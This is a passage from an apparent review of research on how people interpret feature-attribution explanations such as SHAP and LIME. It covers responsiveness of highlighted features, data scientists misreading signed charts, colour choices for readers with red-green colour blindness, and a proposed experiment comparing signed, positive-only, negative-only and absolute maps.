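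An explanation can get the direction right and still be useless as advice. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls a feature responsive if a person could change the decision by altering it, given what they are able to change. For a linear model of credit applications, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations highlighted no responsive features, although 41% of the rejected applicants could have reversed the decision by changing just one feature. These failures come from which features the explanations highlight, since direction is not a problem in a linear model. The calculation did not involve readers, but someone who took these explanations as advice would often have wasted their effort.

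### Experts reading signed charts

Professional training does not prevent misreading. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a generalised additive model, whose score is the sum of one curve per feature. Both tools display positive and negative contributions. The data recorded whether people earned more than $50,000, and Kaur and colleagues had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, so that being 38 appeared to raise the chance of a high income.

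Only four of the 11 participants showed any suspicion. One saw that age 38 had the highest positive influence, could not explain it, and decided that it made sense anyway. The positive sign correctly described the model but reflected an error in the data. The participants were still confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were no less likely to consider the explanations reasonable. Many participants made up stories to fit what they saw. One, who had seen the genuine SHAP charts, wrote that the model was right to give widowed people a higher probability of a high income because they were more likely to inherit.

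Participants also made errors because the charts had different ranges. One complained about this, but many others did not notice and misjudged how much each feature had contributed. The study did not compare signed charts with unsigned ones, so it cannot show whether signs made any of these errors more or less common.

### Red and green

Lai and colleagues used red and green highlights. Before the experiment, they asked participants to name the colour of a highlighted word and excluded anyone who answered incorrectly. The check was sensible, but they therefore showed the benefit of signed highlights only for people who can distinguish the two colours.

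Such a map may look much like an unsigned one to readers with red-green colour blindness, and unsigned highlights did not significantly help people in the same experiment. Captum and LIME use the same pair of colours for signed images, but SHAP uses red and blue, which these readers can usually tell apart more easily. Printing a plus or minus sign next to each word would avoid the problem in text. None of these studies tested the alternatives with colour-blind readers.

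### Comparisons that are still missing

These experiments omit most of the possible comparisons between displays. None tested a negative-only map or compared an absolute map with a positive-only one. None showed the same attributions to different readers in all four displays. The experiments that varied which signs people saw used text and two classes, and the ophthalmologists' comparison of retina maps did not vary sign. It is therefore unknown whether the advantage of signed highlights on hotel reviews extends to images, where positive and negative pixels are often side by side.

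More recent work examines other properties of explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies how correct the attributions are in an artificial time-series task and measures how well people can predict the model's output. A similar experiment could vary the sign, but it would have to prevent people from predicting the output just by counting colours.

One way to test how people read these explanations would be to ask them what happens when the input changes. Readers could see one of the four maps of the film review (signed, positive-only, negative-only or absolute) and then say whether deleting "dull" would raise or lower the probability of "favourable". The signed and negative-only maps show the answer. Readers of the absolute map would have to guess from the word's meaning, and readers of the positive-only map might expect no change. A second question, about deleting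 "superb", would distinguish readers of the signed map from readers of the negative-only map. To keep readers from relying on common sense, the review would also need words like "problems", whose effect on the classifier is the opposite of what readers would expect.
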